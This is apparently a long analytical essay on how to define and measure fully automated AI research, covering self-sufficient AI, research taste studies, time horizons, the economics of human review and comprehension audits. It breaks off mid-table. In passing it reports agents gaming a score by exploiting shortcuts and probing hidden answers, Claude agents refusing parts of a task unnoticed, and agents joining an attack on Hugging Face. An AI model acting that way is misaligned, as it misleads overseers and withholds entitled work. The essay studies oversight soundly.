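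Some experiments also need people as subjects. For example, a company has to try an AI tutor with children to find out whether it helps them learn. Other experiments need a laboratory, because even the best experts in many fields can't work out the answer without trial and error. CSET thinks companies could conceivably automate AI research fully and still lack the data to make AI useful in other fields. Whether the missing data would make the automation incomplete depends on what counts as better AI. If AI only has to get better at designing AI, the company may not need either kind of experiment.

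### AI production and self-sufficient AI

Cotra avoids some of these problems by treating the supply chain separately. On Planned Obsolescence, she distinguishes AI research from AI production, which includes chip factories, the companies that equip them, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. She applies the milestones of adequacy, parity and supremacy to each, making six in total. She expects research to pass all three first. The resulting AI could then learn mining, electrical engineering and robot control from far less data than today's systems need, so automating production would mainly require building enough machines.

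The furthest boundary is self-sufficient AI, Cotra's term for AI systems that could survive and grow without humans. She writes on Planned Obsolescence that the AI might at first make room for more copies of itself by improving its code. Eventually it would need robots to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations.

To reach this milestone, AI must actually be doing the work, not just be able to do it. If AI could run power plants but people still ran them, the AI might not be able to build and deploy enough robots in time after the people died. Cotra thinks companies would hand over the work within a couple of years of AI being able to do it. She also expects a period when a few people still do scattered jobs and nobody knows how hard those people would be to replace.

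In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra put the chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years at more than half. Lee put it below 10% within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens. They disagreed mainly about physical work and knowledge that nobody has written down.

Lee argues that robot hands lack the touch and precision of human hands, and that robots break down too often. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't economical, even if it works well until then. Lee once expected one company's pavement delivery robots to be everywhere soon. Six years later, the company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Even where machines do 99% of a job, a person may have to do the rest on site, for example at a particular mine in Chile.

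Cotra thinks robots' main weakness is their intelligence, not their bodies, so better AI could make existing designs much more useful. She also thinks AI might bypass ordinary robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines. Lee agrees that a smart enough AI would probably find some way, but thinks it could take decades.

Lee's other argument is about tacit knowledge, which people use without having written it down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs.

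Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI on this knowledge before anyone disappears, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could recover the rest from textbooks and experiments. Her first reply is persuasive for chip factories, where demand is high, but weaker for their thousands of less profitable suppliers. She expects general-purpose robots to fill that gap, so the argument again depends on whether such robots will be good enough.

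Even if Lee is right about this, companies could still automate research within a few years, because agents can write code and run experiments on chips that people made. His argument matters more to the question of whether AI could survive without humanity. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to keep it running, and she wants someone to track that number. Lee expects that AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them, but that it would need far more than a few thousand people.

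### Lists of tasks go out of date

Even if people agreed on a boundary, the work inside it could change. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives an example from the history of neural networks. Researchers once had to work out by hand, for each family of models, the formulas for adjusting a network to reduce its errors, which was slow and easy to get wrong. A program called Theano and its successors then automated this task completely, so a list of research tasks from before Theano would include work that software now does. As in the expanding-pie model, researchers moved on to building models that had been too laborious to attempt.

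A list of tasks can also leave out the work that turns out to matter most, and Epoch AI warns that its own list could "completely miss the action". For example, an AI that mass-produces training environments might do poorly at most of the sixty-odd tasks on that list while improving its successors at an unprecedented rate.

A removal test avoids this weakness because it requires a list of people instead of tasks. If agents discovered a new way to improve models, r would rise even if nobody had a name for the work. Whoever ran the test would still have to decide whether to remove data contractors and chip factory workers too.

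## Whether choosing the research goals counts

Suppose a company's agents write all the code, run all the experiments and interpret all the results, but twelve people still decide what the agents work on. Cotra's 25% test removes the twelve if they are technical staff but not if they are executives, so whether the company passes might depend on their job titles. Settling this requires deciding whether choosing goals is part of research.

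### Four levels of choice

People who argue about this often have different choices in mind. The sparse-attention project involves at least four.

| Level | What someone decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What counts as a better AI system | Models should handle long texts more cheaply |
| Agenda | Which problems to pursue, and with how much compute | Spend a tenth of this year's compute on cheaper attention |
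| Project | Which approach to test, and how to judge it | Skip most comparisons in a small model and measure its prediction error |
| Next step | What to do after each result | Look for a mistake in the code before giving up on the idea |

Anthropic describes its employees as moving up through similar levels. New staff fix a button that someone has reported as broken, more experienced staff find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior staff decide what a team should build next quarter. AI may not advance through these levels in the same order.

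AI agents may be able to tell roughly where a field is heading but not find a good project there. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had agents write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature from before 2026, then compared them with the papers that researchers in the same four fields published in 2026. The agents' ideas matched those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. But the agents came up with the same problems and motivations far more often than the same concrete approaches and plans.

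An unusual proposal might be an opportunity that everyone else has missed, so agreement with other researchers isn't the same as good judgment. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had experts rate proposals and papers without knowing which came from AI. The experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. The models tested included inexpensive ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so stronger models might do better.

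### Direction as ownership

One position is that people who only state a purpose own the research but don't do any of it. A shoe company's shareholders want it to make a profit, and they can replace its directors, but they don't make shoes. If machines did everything else, most people would say the company had fully automated shoemaking. On this view, a laboratory has also fully automated its research if its people ask once a year for a more capable and safer model and leave the rest to agents.

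The view that choosing goals isn't part of research has the advantage of treating people and machines alike. A charity that pays a university to study cancer isn't one of the researchers, even if the research would never have happened without its money. If wanting a cure doesn't count as research when people do the work, it is hard to see why it should count when machines do. SAE International made a similar choice when it left choosing the destination out of its definition of the driving task.

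However, shareholders and passengers can easily say what they want, because accountants can calculate profit and a destination has an address. "A better model" is much less definite. Somebody has to decide whether a model that writes better code but invents more facts is an improvement, and then devise tests to detect the difference. These tests also need replacing as models improve. Anthropic notes that models went from low single digits to near the maximum on SWE-bench, a standard test of fixing software faults, in only two years. Someone then has to decide what to measure next, and CSET considers designing benchmarks part of a research scientist's job. The ownership argument is therefore persuasive for people who only state a purpose, but less so for people who also have to work out how to measure it.

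### Choosing the problem as the heart of research

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues almost the opposite about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Africa thinks AI is rapidly automating the technical work, so the main bottleneck is turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which of them matter.

For example, many researchers worry about "deceptive alignment", in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Before agents can run a thousand experiments on this, somebody has to define it precisely enough to write a test and be confident that the test detects pretence and not something else. AI can suggest many definitions, but in March 2026 Africa expected that, for at least the next 18 months, people would still have to judge which one captured the original worry.

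On this view, a laboratory that has automated everything except the choice of problem has automated the easier part. Automating the rest also makes a bad choice more wasteful. If agents let a researcher run 400 projects a year instead of four, a badly chosen agenda wastes a hundred times as many projects.

There is also reason to expect machines to learn this choice late. Trehan and Chopra (2026) point out in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* that researchers often have to pick a direction before they have a reliable measure of success. An agent trying to speed up code learns within minutes whether a change worked. A company may need a year to learn whether an agenda was good, and it never learns what the agendas it rejected would have produced.

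Anthropic accepts that this is a natural objection to its evidence of automation, and that today's training methods may not produce such judgment. It replies that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If that is right, a company that lost everyone who set its agenda might hardly slow down for a year, then fall behind when it needed a new idea. A one-year removal test would therefore make those people look dispensable, even if a ten-year test might show that the company needed them.

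### Judgment as one more ability

Others see research judgment as a skill machines haven't yet mastered. Anthropic suggests that "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, might resemble explaining why a joke is funny, which AI systems at first couldn't do and then learned. On this view, choosing goals would count as research, but it wouldn't be a permanent obstacle to full automation.

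The best evidence on how well AI can choose research goals concerns the next step, working on a problem that has already been chosen. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with human experts on eight research problems. It measured taste by how much compute a researcher's experiments use, so a model that reaches the best expert's score with half the compute has twice the expert's taste. By this measure, the taste of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The three-month estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 5 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also count picking interesting problems as part of taste, but they didn't test it, because they supplied the problems.

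Anthropic examined sessions from early 2026 in which one of its researchers and Claude worked on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that moment and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It judged the model's step better in 51% of cases for Anthropic's best model from November 2025, and in 64% for its best model from April 2026.

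This doesn't mean that Claude now chooses better than the researchers do, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. A second researcher might well have beaten the first one too. Anthropic warns against treating the result as a like-for-like comparison. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten had room for improvement and the other nine were strong, a model that won 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would win about 24% overall. The judge was also a Claude model, so it may have shared some of the models' preferences.

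The improvement between the two models is more informative than either percentage, because it doesn't depend on how good the researchers were. But it amounts to only about 17 of the 129 moments.

Evidence about how well AI chooses projects is less encouraging. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six recent models seven new papers on language processing and asked for small experiments inspired by each. AI judges considered 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new. But most of the experiments built on the paper or checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. The agents ranked their proposals, but Kanke found no evidence that the experiment an agent ranked highest was better than the one it wrote down first. Kanke didn't give the same task to human researchers, who may also mostly propose the obvious next experiment.

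*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the paper estimates that researchers would score 77%. To get even that much agreement, Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs, then kept only strongly held preferences and proposal pairs with clearly different scores.

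Trehan and Chopra found similar disagreement when they asked people which of two directions a project should take next. Ten participants made 95 choices, and only 61% matched the direction that the project's own authors had recommended. Such disagreement makes it harder to tell when a machine has acquired research judgment. Everyone can agree on whether a program runs faster, but if good researchers often disagree about what to study, a model that disagrees with them may have poor judgment or merely different preferences.

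There is hardly any evidence about agents setting research agendas. Kanke notes that METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found no sign of a company leaving its research agenda or budget to agents. The companies may think agents would do this badly, or they may want people to decide even if agents would do it well.

### Why planning takes up so little text

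OpenAI reported in September 2026 that high-level planning was still a "minimal fraction" of its agents' output, measured in tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write). Fortune (2026) described this as a minimal share of the work that researchers hand off, but the amount of text is a poor measure of work, especially for planning.

An agent might write two million tokens while coding, testing and debugging sparse attention, then write a 400-token memo recommending that the company abandon the idea. The memo is 0.02% of the text, but it may determine whether any of the rest was useful. If agents took over all of OpenAI's planning, planning would probably still be a tiny fraction of their output, because deciding to do something usually takes far fewer words than doing it. The low figure could therefore occur whether people did nearly all the planning or none of it.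 OpenAI's plain statement that people still set its research priorities is much better evidence of who does the planning.

### An experiment in which people chose only the problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, published by Anthropic in April 2026) came close to separating the choice of problem from the rest of the research. In the project, agents tried to find ways of training a strong AI model using only a weaker model as its teacher. This problem is a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise AI more capable than themselves.

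The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered:

share recovered = (result − weak teacher's result) / (ceiling − weak teacher's result)

The ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the weak teacher gets 60% of the answers right and the ceiling is 80%, a method that reaches 70% recovers half the gap and scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings with one another. They also succeeded with several approaches that the researchers had expected to fail.

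In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), people chose the purpose, the problem and the score, while agents chose the methods and every next step. Anthropic concluded that setting the direction was the only meaningful role people played, but this role involved a good deal of work. The team chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it had a single objective measure of success, and they tried to remove patterns in the data that agents could exploit.

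The agents still used other tricks, none of which the researchers had predicted. One agent found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher. Agents also worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had to find and disqualify these results. An owner who only wanted "better supervision of strong models" might have accepted them.

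The genuine results didn't fully transfer either. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, the score improved by half a point, too small a change to distinguish from chance. The team suspected that the cause was how it had applied the method.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that similar agents had more success in a later project, finding ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and privacy violations. Their best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, agents closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score in 60 hours, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. These results make it less likely that such agents can only find tricks that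 work in one narrow setting. But people again chose the ten kinds of misbehaviour and the tests that measured them.

### When an instruction is too small to count

If choosing a problem and a score counts as research, these projects were only partly automated. But a definition that counts even the bare instruction "make a better model" as human direction would be useless to forecasters and regulators, because no system could ever qualify as fully automated. Somebody has to start the system and want something from it. Letting the agents choose their own purpose wouldn't help, since people would have built the agents.

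A definition that ignored all human instructions would be just as bad, because a company could claim full automation while its best scientists wrote detailed research plans every morning, as long as it called the plans a "purpose".

A sensible limit on how much direction humans can give under full automation depends on whether it matters who gives it. Anyone could tell the agents to "make a better model." If daily visits from the company's best scientist produce better results than that instruction alone, the scientist is still doing some of the research, even if each visit lasts five minutes. Otherwise, the scientist adds nothing to the research.

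It also makes sense to treat the purpose differently from the other three levels, because the retained rate is meaningful only if "progress" means the same thing with and without people. If the agents switched from making models useful to customers to making them good at chess, dividing one kind of progress by the other would not measure how much progress was retained. The purpose therefore has to stay fixed during the test, and the people who state it can count as owners. The agenda, the projects and the next steps can vary while the purpose stays the same, so choosing them can count as research.

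### How little direction is enough

A company could then measure how rarely and how briefly people can give direction before the results suffer. It would give the same agents the same purpose and the same compute, vary the amount of direction, and compare their progress. The results might look like this, with 1 meaning as much progress as under full human direction:

| Length of each instruction | Every day | Every month | Once a year |
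|---|---|---|---|
| A page | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| A sentence | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

If the company accepts a loss of up to 10%, its agents need either a sentence of direction from people each day or a page each month. If a sentence a month is enough the following year, people are clearly doing less to set the direction, whether or not anyone calls the research fully automated.

The weak-to-strong project offers one real comparison between agents with and without suggested research directions. Each of its nine agents began with a different and deliberately vague suggestion, such as changing how much weight to give different training examples. When the team left these suggestions out, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and scored a little under 0.69, almost three times the human result. The short suggestions therefore seem to account for roughly 30% of the final score.

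More direction didn't always help. In less formal trials, Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer try a quick test before committing to a full one. A small amount of direction may work best.

Those few words may not have required any judgment, though. They seem to have helped mainly by sending the agents in different directions, and chapter titles from a textbook might have worked just as well. Wen and colleagues think it is debatable whether agents need taste or just diversity. A careful test would therefore also replace the human instructions with random or machine-written ones of the same length, and if the results stayed the same, the people would have added nothing.

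This comparison would also give fair credit to a scientist who thinks for three months and then writes a single sentence. Counting words would make her contribution look trivial, but if the sentence was good, the agents would do worse with one they wrote themselves.

Ordinary research still seems to need more frequent direction than the weak-to-strong project did. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some of those interventions may have only corrected mistakes, so a company using this measure would have to record corrections separately from changes of direction.

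The measure works least well for testing whether agents can set the research agenda. Agents could go a year without instructions and make excellent progress on problems that people chose just before the year began. To find out whether the agents could choose the next problems, the company would have to leave them alone until the old ones ran out.

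## How reliable AI must be before nobody checks

A company whose agents need only a page of direction each year may still want someone to check what they produce. Checking usually takes less time than doing the work, so one person can check many agents, and this job could outlast most of the others. Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code and only review it once Claude's code is as good as theirs. If they can't read as fast as Claude writes, their reviews will delay everything else. The Decoder reports that human review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

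A company could remove this bottleneck immediately by letting agents approve their own work. Whether that is wise depends largely on how reliable the agents are.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose an experiment takes 100 steps, one wrong step ruins it, and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 100 steps succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is very useful, but a company that ran 1,000 of its experiments would get about 100 bad results without knowing which.

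Agents can become more reliable by catching and fixing their own mistakes. An agent that makes mistakes in 1% of its steps but fixes 90% of those mistakes is as reliable as one that gets 99.9% of steps right the first time.

METR measures reliability over whole tasks, using the 50% time horizon it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI system's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026.

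Half the time is far too seldom for work that nobody checks. METR (2026) notes that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. If the risk of failure is the same in every minute of a task, a system with a 50% horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability

P = 0.5^(t/h)

For P to be 99%, t can be only about 1.45% of h. A horizon of 16 hours therefore shrinks to about 14 minutes.

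METR's data depart from this assumption, mostly in a direction that makes it harder to stop checking. A constant risk would make the 80% horizon about 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, but in METR's original paper it was roughly five times shorter. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall by the same factor each time a task doubles in length. Extending that curve to higher success rates gives even shorter horizons than a constant risk does.

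| Required success rate | Task length with a constant risk of failure | Task length on a curve like METR's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 98% | 28 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |

The bottom two rows are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need about 300 very different tasks of each length and almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of a mistake in the test, even a perfect system would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

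*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to distrust the bottom rows. Its analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems found that 2-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. In that range, cutting work into smaller pieces would barely improve AI's reliability on each piece, and slightly raising the required success rate could shorten the horizon from half an hour to a couple of minutes.

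Failures also cluster in particular tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, on tasks close to its horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times, so if every run had an independent and roughly even chance of success, GPT-5 would have passed all six on only a few percent of the tasks. A company that can tell which tasks are in the reliable third could leave those unchecked, but otherwise it has to check everything.

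The 16-hour figure is uncertain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time, and METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that systematic errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. The pace of growth is much more certain. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, which has recently doubled every four months or so. If METR is right, the 99% horizon will reach 16 hours two to two and a half years after the 50% horizon did.

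### When a review stops paying for itself

A company can decide whether to keep human review by comparing what a review saves with what it costs. Review is worth keeping while

(error rate) × (share of errors the reviewer catches) × (loss per error) > (cost of a review)

Suppose 2% of an agent's changes to the training code contain a serious error, an engineer who reviews the changes catches half of these errors, and each one she misses wastes $50,000 of compute. Reviewing a change then saves an average of 2% × 50% × $50,000 = $500. If a review costs $200 of her time, the company should keep paying for reviews until the error rate falls below 0.8%. At 0.5%, for example, a review saves only $125.

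Rare disasters can reverse the answer, for example if one change in 10,000 also damages the company's main model so badly that repairing it costs $10 million.

| Type of error | Error rate | Share caught | Loss per error | Saving per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5% | 50% | $50,000 | $125 |
| Disaster | 0.01% | 50% | $10 million | $500 |

Together the savings come to $625, so review is again worth its $200 cost. But disasters raise the overall error rate only from 0.5% to 0.51%, so a company that watched just that rate would stop reviewing. The answer also depends on how often people catch disasters. If the engineer catches only 5% of them, a review saves $175 in total, which is less than it costs.

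To be 95% confident that disasters happen less than once in 10,000 changes, the company would have to see about 30,000 changes in a row without one. It would also have to be sure that someone would have noticed any that occurred.

Because the damage from an error varies so much between jobs, review will probably disappear from some long before others. A company might stop reviewing changes to an internal dashboard this year but still require someone to approve a three-month training run ten years later. By then it might have dropped 99% of its reviews, keeping only those for decisions where a mistake would do the most damage.

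### Work with and without an automatic score

Where software can check the result, agents don't have to be reliable. An agent that succeeds half the time at speeding up a piece of code can keep trying until it passes a test that measures the speed and confirms that the output is unchanged. If its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 99.9%. Trying again doesn't help on tasks like the one-third that GPT-5 always failed, but the test still shows that the agent has failed, so a bad result doesn't mislead anyone.

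The quality of other work becomes clear late or never. If a bug in an agent's code leads it to conclude wrongly that sparse attention doesn't work, the company drops the idea and may never discover the mistake. The mistake doesn't appear in any record of errors. A company that relies on those records will underestimate its error rate and, if it follows the review rule, stop checking too soon. A short removal test would miss such errors too.

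AI also seems to be less reliable at this kind of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's measurements. One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored. They considered none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). AI models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, which is a kind of checking. Earlier that month, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with a verifiable result, but probably could not fully automate AI research.

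Scores from automatic tests can make AI look more dependable than it is. METR found that results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two strongest on Epoch AI's index of ability, on tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

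Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark results with figures from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, METR-style estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete were 33 times the length that the same models managed at OpenAI, and 41 times the length at Google. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because Naam inferred the METR-style estimates from a different index of AI ability and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap, which suggests that agents need more checking in real work than their benchmark results imply.

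### When AI checks AI

A second AI system could review what the first one wrote, instead of a human. This takes so little compute that it is worth doing even when it catches few errors, but it helps less if the two systems make the same mistakes.

Suppose an agent makes 200 errors in 10,000 changes, and an AI reviewer catches 80% of the errors it can see. The table compares reviewers that can see every error with reviewers that share the agent's blind spots and can see only half of the errors.

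| Who reviews the work | Errors left if AI reviewers can see all of them | Errors left if AI reviewers can see only half |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 200 |
| One AI | 40 | 120 |
| Two AIs | 8 | 104 |
| Two AIs and a person | 6 | 73 |

With shared blind spots, the second AI reviewer removes only 16 errors, and adding more could not bring the total below 100. The person in the last row catches just 30% of errors, a far smaller share than an AI reviewer catches among the errors it can see. She still removes 31 errors in the right-hand column, because the errors she misses are unrelated to the ones the AI reviewers miss, but she removes only two in the left-hand column. A person who is a worse reviewer than the AIs can therefore be worth keeping for a long time, provided that she misses different errors.

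It is unclear how far AI systems share blind spots. METR reports that different models' results on its tasks are correlated, so if one model fails a task, another is more likely to fail it too. Two copies of the same model would presumably share even more failures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who describes having "no choice" but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first produced. According to roon, people were still reading the code a model generation or so earlier.

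The best published figure on AI review comes from Anthropic, which has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website, and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of them before they reached users. That is a good result, because some very capable engineers had missed these bugs.

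The comparison is weaker evidence about whether Claude can check its own work. Anthropic describes the bugs as its engineers' mistakes, so the comparison shows an AI system catching human errors, and Claude's own errors may be harder for it to see. The reviewer would also have missed two thirds of the bugs, and the figure leaves out false alarms, which take time to investigate.

Even so, an AI reviewer this good makes human review less valuable. In the earlier example, if the AI reviewer first caught a third of the ordinary errors, a human review would save about $83 instead of $125. The more the AI reviewer catches, the harder it is to justify paying a person to read the same change, unless the person catches things the AI can't.

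AI also makes mistakes when it helps people investigate other AI. After hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, outside investigators used AI agents to go through the records, including about 1,300 very long transcripts. Mint Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that these agents repeatedly omitted evidence, made errors and were overconfident. The investigators recognized these problems because they knew enough to check the agents' work.

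### How much people still check

AI companies already accept a lot of code that no person has read. Bodkin and colleagues report that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, places the company at a stage where automatic reviews check the code and people manage "by exception", stepping in only when something looks wrong. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

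Managing by exception, where people review only the cases that get flagged, works only if those cases reach someone who has time for them. Mint Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026, Anthropic was receiving training environments faster than it could vet them, and the cases its systems flagged were waiting for human review. Problems can also go unflagged. In an incident Anthropic disclosed in August, Claude agents refused to do parts of a task, and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later, according to a Benzinga article on Webull.

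Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, lists oversight of agents as one of three things AI companies should measure publicly, along with how much of the research AI performs and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures. Bodkin and colleagues object that none of the measures Anthropic or OpenAI has published covers whether staff understand the work. How often people step in comes closest, but someone can send work back because a test failed without understanding why it failed.

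Outsiders can see some of this in open-source projects. Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that the amount of code was rising while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. Code from automated accounts received far fewer still. This suggests that reviewers may be paying less attention, but comments are a crude measure of that. A reviewer may have nothing to say about a correct change, and comments per line fall whenever code grows faster than comments, even if every reviewer works as hard as before.

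### Losing the skill to check

The review rule assumes that a reviewer catches a fixed share of errors. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to expect that share to fall. She was writing about operators of automated industrial plants, whose remaining job was to watch the machines and take over when something went wrong.

Operators keep a skill by using it, so those who only watch gradually lose the ability to take over. They are also poor at watching, because people find it hard to pay attention for long when almost nothing happens. And they have to take over only when conditions are unusual, which is when the job requires the most skill. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned by running it themselves, but their successors would never have that experience.

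Today's AI researchers are like that first generation. They can spot a suspicious training curve because they spent years producing them. In 2026, one Anthropic employee told the company that they hadn't written any code in about five months. Someone who joins now might never write much code. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those who worked with AI were worse at understanding, reading and debugging the code, and on average they were not significantly faster.

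Suppose the engineer in the earlier example gets worse at reviewing and catches 10% of errors instead of 50%, while the agent's error rate stays at 2%. Each review now saves 2% × 10% × $50,000 = $100, which is less than it costs, so under the rule the company should stop reviewing. Nobody would then check the agents, although they were no more reliable than before. Unchecked errors would cost an average of $1,000 per change, of which her reviews had been preventing only a tenth. Human review can therefore stop being worth paying for because a company's reviewers have become worse, and from outside this looks the same as an improvement in its AI.

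Bainbridge's argument has limits when applied to AI research. A plant operator may have minutes to act, but an engineer can usually stop an experiment and take a week to study the problem, with AI to explain the code. Companies could also keep people in practice by having them do some of the work themselves, as airlines do with pilots. But this would take time, and competitors might not do it.

### Audits of what people understand

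Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to find out whether the people who approve AI's work still understand it. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it, as examiners question a student about a thesis. The people being questioned may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions.

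Between them, the researchers must thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and the reasons for their decisions, and they must know the findings. They don't have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, because the whole field has trouble with that. Auditors look for evidence that the team already understood the work when it was approved. If the team fails, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team has filled the gaps in its understanding.

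The auditors would need only a modest sample to discover a widespread problem. If a share f of all projects would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n, by the same compounding that makes long experiments likely to fail. A 99% chance of finding a failure takes 17 audits when a quarter of projects would fail, and 90 when 5% would.

Bodkin and colleagues know of no leading AI company that makes such evidence a condition for continuing its work, so nobody knows how many teams would pass. The audits would also slow research down, and passing one wouldn't prove that a team could catch a subtle error. Still, if two companies both reported that a person approved every change, only an audit would show that at one of them nobody could explain what the changes did.

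### An approver who does not understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless", which seems slightly too strong. A manager who can't read the code may still notice that a result is too good to be true and ask for a second run. If this catches errors that would otherwise get through, she contributes to the research. Accountability may also help. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

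A company could measure what an approver adds by replacing her with a program that approves everything for some of the work. If the results are just as good, she isn't catching anything that matters. When the quality of the work takes a long time to become clear, the company could plant known errors and count how many she stops. It should also compare her with a program that rejects the same number of changes at random, since anyone who rejects enough changes will stop some errors by luck.

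An approver who does no better than chance contributes nothing to the research. Removing her wouldn't slow the company's progress and might speed it up slightly. By the strict standard of Pistillo and colleagues, the company still wouldn't be fully automated, because a person authorizes the work. She may have other reasons to be there, such as a legal duty or the power to call a halt. But her signature isn't evidence that people still do part of the company's research, which is as automated as it would be without her.

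## Rare remaining tasks and uneven abilities

If AI does 99% of a company's research, the other 1% may be unimportant, or the company may be unable to do without the people who do it. Someone can approve every change without adding anything, and someone who does hardly any work can still be needed for everything.

### How much the last per cent slows research down

Suppose machines take over a share f of the work in a project and do it s times as fast as people. People still need 1 − f of the original time for their part, and the machines need f/s for theirs. The project therefore goes faster by a factor of

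S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, because the same formula gives the gain from speeding up only part of a computation.

| Share automated | Machines 10 times as fast | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited speed |
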